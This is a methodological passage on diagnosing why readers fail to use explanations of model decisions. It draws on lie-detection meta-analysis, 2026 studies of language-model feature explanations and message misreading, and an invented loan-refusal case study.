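Here r is the correlation between lying and being judged a liar. R_lie measures how well the cues predict lying, and R_judge measures how well they predict the judgements. G, the *matching index*, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it is high when judges weigh the cues as they should. Hartwig and Bond combined the results of many studies and compared them with an existing summary of 249 studies of other kinds of judgement.

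| | Accuracy (r) | Cues predict the truth | Cues predict the judgement | Matching (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detection | .21 | .36 | .63 | .93 |
| Other judgements | .56 | .80 | .81 | .80 |

(The bottom row does not multiply exactly, because each figure is an average over studies.)

In lie detection, weak cues limit accuracy more than judges' errors in using them. If judges used the cues perfectly, accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. If the cues were as informative as in other tasks and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise to .47. Judges can therefore be nearly useless as a group even when they use the right cues.

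The .93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated G indirectly, dividing .21 by the other two factors, which came from different sets of studies. They also note that G falls to between .73 and .86 if the errors of the two regressions correlate as they do in other research. Even then, perfect matching would add far less accuracy than stronger cues would. But R_lie covers only the cues that researchers thought to record, so a skilled judge might still notice one they missed.

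The same calculation could work for explanations when a study has many messages. In the film-review task, the cues would be the words that erasure selected. One regression would predict the classifier's label from those words, and the other would predict the reader's answer from the same words. If the words hardly predict the label, the messages are weak. If they predict it well but G is low, the reader gives the words the wrong weight.

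### Checking the answer key

Researchers should check that a failure is real before attributing it to the explainer or the reader. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe what activates individual internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini scored, from 0 to 1, how well each description matched a reference label from Neuronpedia, a public database of such features. The reference labels were also generated automatically.

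Li and colleagues then examined 100 descriptions that had scored 0.

| Source of the zero | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous or wrong reference label | 43.5 |
| Genuine error by the explainer | 27 |
| Feature so rarely active that it is hard to describe | 18 |
| Mistake by the GPT-4.1-mini judge | 11 |

One feature responded to phrases like "rather than". The trained model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the reference label was about technical terms for computational processes, so the description scored 0.

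More than half of the apparent failures thus came from the labels or the judge. The explainer caused 27 percent, or 45 percent if it should have handled the rare features, which Li and colleagues also count as explainer errors. With 100 cases, each figure is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points. A separate test also suggests that the labels are noisy, because the trained model's descriptions predicted the feature's activity slightly better than the reference labels did.

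The audit covered only scores of zero, so it would have missed descriptions that scored well because they agreed with a wrong label. Researchers who check only failures will correct only the errors that lowered the explainer's score, and will therefore overstate its quality. They should audit some successes as well.

In a prediction test, the equivalent check is to run the target again on the item, look for a second meaning in the question, and have another person mark the answer. This takes much less work than recruiting more readers.

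### Changing one partner at a time

If the question and answer key are sound, the next test is to give the same message to a *reference receiver*, a reader known to be strong. If this reader predicts correctly with the message but not without it, the message contained the necessary information, at least for someone with that reader's knowledge. For example, a loan officer who reads "debt coverage is too low" already knows what "debt coverage" means.

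A failure by the reference receiver is harder to interpret. The message may lack the information, or the receiver may be strong in general but unused to this kind of message. Researchers should first confirm that the reference receiver succeeds with similar messages. It also must not have trained with the explainer, because its success could then depend on a code that only the two share.

In the other half of the test, the failing readers get a message from a *reference explainer*, one whose messages similar readers have understood before. If they now succeed, they can do the task, and the original message caused the failure. If they fail again, they may lack knowledge the task requires, or the question may confuse them.

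A single correct answer is weak evidence that a reader understood the explanation when the target has only two outputs, because a guess would be right half the time. The machine reader that got the *Pallbearer* label right may have guessed, so that one answer doesn't establish it as a successful reference receiver. Five independent readers would all guess correctly only about 3 percent of the time, but five calls to one language model don't count as five independent readers.

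### What the reader understood and what it did

A reader can understand a message and still give the wrong answer, for instance by miscalculating. Asking readers to explain their answers is a poor way to find out whether they understood, because people can be wrong about what influences their judgements. In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, people mentioned gaze most often as a sign of lying, but when Hartwig and Bond examined actual judgements, eye contact had less influence than most other cues (a correlation of −.15). A question with a correct answer is a better test of understanding.

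Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, gave such a test to five language models. The messages were questions from six collections, including trivia, so each message set a task instead of explaining a model's behaviour. Each receiver answered the question in one call. In separate calls, it chose whether the message was asking for the intended task, a similar task, or "none of these". For many questions, the intended task was to name a particular thing and the alternative was to give its category. Each receiver got six of these probes per message, with varied wording and option order.

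The separate calls matter because the receiver might otherwise have used the options to work out how to read the message before it answered. The test covered 6,629 messages and five receivers, or 33,145 message-receiver pairs.

The receivers misread 4.4 percent of the pairs but answered wrongly in 59.5 percent. In 56.4 percent of pairs, they identified the task correctly and still answered wrongly, so about 95 percent of the wrong answers followed a correct reading. Clearer wording would probably not have helped with most of those. The receivers also answered correctly in 32 percent of the pairs they had misread. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would have counted those misreadings as successes.

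On the same messages, misreading ranged from 1.7 percent for Qwen to 10.7 percent for Nemotron, but the probe caused part of this difference. The table shows misreading rates in percent by the intended task's position in the list of options.

| Receiver | All probes | Intended task last | Intended task first or second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 10.7 | 24.5 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
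| gpt-oss | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemma | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Nemotron tended to avoid the last option. Without the probes that listed the intended task last, the range shrinks to between 1.5 and 5.5 percent, and Mistral replaces Nemotron as the worst receiver. Receivers still differ by a factor of nearly four, so the difference is real but much smaller than it first appears.

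There is another reason to doubt that every recorded misreading was a real one. A receiver that has misunderstood the task should answer wrongly much more often than one that has understood it, but on five of the six collections the two error rates differed by at most five percentage points. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that reading and answering are separate problems. It could also mean that a receiver sometimes understood the message but answered the probe incorrectly.

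### Repairing one side

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to remove it and see whether the failure goes away. Yang and colleagues tried this with 1,579 new questions. They first measured which features of a message, such as a long question or a pronoun, made each receiver more likely to misread it. Another language model then rewrote the questions to remove the riskiest features, and a separate check rejected any version that changed the task. For comparison, the same model also rewrote the questions with only the instruction to make the message clearer.

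| Receiver | Original misread (%) | Generic rewrite (%) | Targeted rewrite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 8.7 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemma | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 4.16 | 3.85 | 2.31 |

Targeted rewriting reduced misreading by 44 percent and helped all five receivers, while generic rewriting helped two and slightly harmed three. Nearly all the targeted rewrites kept the question and added a line saying what kind of answer was wanted, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." The original messages often left this out, and this omission was the riskiest feature for every receiver.

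This was a shared defect of the kind that variance components miss. In the test of the 33,145 pairs, every message came from one template, so there was no variation between senders. Misreading varied only between receivers and between messages. Changing the message removed more than half of Nemotron's misreadings and half of Mistral's, although researchers looking only at the variation might have concluded that both models were simply poor readers.

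Even with both versions in the analysis, the receivers would look like the main source of failure. If the original and the targeted rewrite count as two explainers, the usual arithmetic on the published rates attributes 19 percent of the variation to the explainers, 64 percent to the receivers and 17 percent to the interaction. But the receivers differed mainly in how well they coped with the missing line, and the variance between them fell by about nine tenths when the line was added. A large receiver share can therefore reflect differences in how well readers tolerate a defect in the message.

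The 44 percent drop in misreading calls for some caution, because more than half of it came from Nemotron, whose errors depended heavily on the order of the options. Without Nemotron, the drop was 35 percent. The added line may also have made the probe easier, because it states what the probe tests. Wrong answers to the actual questions fell only from 59.3 to 58.3 percent, and the generic rewrites did just as well, at 58.2 percent.

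A repair can also introduce a new fault. An earlier version of the rewriting instructions led the model to copy words such as "kind" and "attribute" into some messages. gpt-oss interpreted these words literally, and on one type of question its misreading rate was 2.65 percentage points higher for the rewritten messages than for the originals. Researchers should therefore test a repair on every kind of receiver, including those that had no trouble before.

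Yang and colleagues repaired only the messages, so their results don't show what training the receivers would have achieved. Lie-detection researchers have tried both approaches, changing the messages and training the receivers. Training judges in the real signs of lying has had little or no effect. In one study that Hartwig and Bond cite, judges improved slightly whether they were trained in real cues or false ones, which suggests that they had mainly become more attentive. Changing what senders do looks more promising. When interviewers asked people to tell their story in reverse order, liars showed more signs of lying and judges became more accurate.

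The bogus training is a useful model for any repair experiment. If researchers teach readers a technical term, they should give a comparison group an equally long lesson on something else. If they add a definition to the message, they should compare it with a version of similar length that has no definition. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the intended change or the extra attention caused any improvement.

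### Whether each reader needs a different message

A large difference between receivers does not mean that each needs its own explanation. Yang and colleagues prove that knowing the receiver is valuable only when it changes which message is best. In terms of accuracy:

value of tailoring = average score with the best message for each reader − average score with the best single message

In the invented study from the first section, lay readers score 70 percent with explainer B, and experts score 80 percent with explainer A. If the groups are equal in size, giving each group its better explainer produces an average of 75 percent. Giving everyone B produces 73 percent, so tailoring raises the average by 2 points, even though the two groups differ by 18 points on average.

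For Yang and colleagues' rewrites, telling the system which model would receive the message barely reduced misreading. The rate was 2.30 percent when the system was given the receiver's identity and 2.31 percent when it had to infer the receiver from past answers. The same added line was best for nearly every receiver.

### Reading the results together

Each result below supports a conclusion but leaves another explanation open. "Intended readers" are the readers who failed.

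| Result | Conclusion it supports | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| The target changes its answer, or two markers disagree | The question or answer key is faulty. | The readers may have misunderstood the message as well. |
| The reference receiver succeeds only with the message | The message contains the information. | The reference receiver filled a gap from its own knowledge. |
| The reference receiver fails, and the intended readers succeed with the reference explainer | The message lacks something or misleads. | The reference receiver is unused to this kind of message. |
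| The reference receiver succeeds, and the intended readers succeed with the reference explainer | The message does not suit these readers. | The reference explainer's message gives away the answer. |
| The reference receiver succeeds, and the intended readers fail even with the reference explainer | The readers lack knowledge or attention. | The question confuses this group. |
| Everyone fails with every message | All the explainers share a defect, or the question is bad. | The target behaves unpredictably on this item. |
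| Readers state the meaning correctly but predict wrongly | They understood the message and could not apply it. | The options in the probe told them the meaning. |
| A repaired message helps every kind of reader | The original had a general defect. | The repair hints at the answer. |
| A repaired message helps only one group | The original did not suit that group. | The other groups were already close to 100 percent. |
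| A sham repair works as well as the real one | The suspected cause is wrong. | Both versions happened to fix the same problem. |

### One loan application from start to finish

An invented example shows how the tests work together. A bank's model refuses a loan to a man who earns 3,000 a month and spends 2,000 of it repaying existing loans. Explainer A writes: "Refused because debt coverage is too low." Readers then have to predict the model's decision about a second man, who is identical except that his repayments are 1,000. The model approves him, but only one of six lay readers predicts this.

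**Is the failure real?** In the study, six lay readers read each of 160 messages. If every message had a true success rate of 70 percent, about two would succeed with at most one of their six readers by chance. The researchers therefore recruit new lay readers and randomly assign them to groups of 40, each shown something different. They also run the model again on both applicants and get the same decisions, so the answer key is correct.

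| Readers | What they see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40 lay readers | No message | 20 (50%) |
| 40 lay readers | A's message | 10 (25%) |
| 20 loan officers | No message | 11 (55%) |
| 20 loan officers | A's message | 18 (90%) |
| 40 lay readers | Reference explainer's message | 34 (85%) |
| 40 lay readers | A's message, longer but with no definition | 12 (30%) |
| 40 lay readers | A's message with a definition of debt coverage | 32 (80%) |
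| 40 lay readers | A lesson on another subject, then A's message | 8 (20%) |
| 40 lay readers | A lesson on loan terms, then A's message | 30 (75%) |

The failure persists with new readers. They do worse with A's message than with no message, so they are probably using it but misunderstanding it.

**Does the message contain the information?** Loan officers serve as the reference receivers. The message raises their success by 35 points (95 percent interval about 10 to 60). Even the low end is an improvement, so the message contains useful information for people who know the term.

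**Can lay readers do the task?** The reference explainer writes, "Refused because repayments on existing loans take up too much of his income." The explanation doesn't mention the second man, but 85 percent of lay readers now predict that he will be approved. They evidently understand the question and can reason about repayments.

After the 40 lay readers given A's message make their predictions, the researchers ask them what "low debt coverage" means. Nine say correctly that income is small compared with repayments, and eight of these predicted approval. Twenty-seven think it means that the man has too little experience of borrowing, in which case a man with smaller repayments would look even worse to the bank. Only one of them predicted approval. The other four are unsure what the term means, and one of them predicted approval.

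**Does a repair work?** Adding a definition raises success by 50 points (interval 31 to 69) over the longer message without one, and the lesson on loan terms raises it by 55 points (interval 37 to 73) over the unrelated lesson. The study is too small to show which repair is better.

The researchers can conclude with some confidence that most lay readers failed because they misunderstood "debt coverage". The explanation was accurate and sufficient for loan officers, so the failure came from using this term with these readers. Both repairs work, and which is better depends on the audience. If the bank sends the explanation to rejected applicants, A should define the term, because the bank can't give every applicant a lesson. If the explanation is for trainee loan officers, teaching them the term makes more sense.

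The conclusion covers one message. To find out whether the term also explains A's low average with lay readers, the researchers would have to add the definition to A's other messages that use the term and test the revised messages on new readers.
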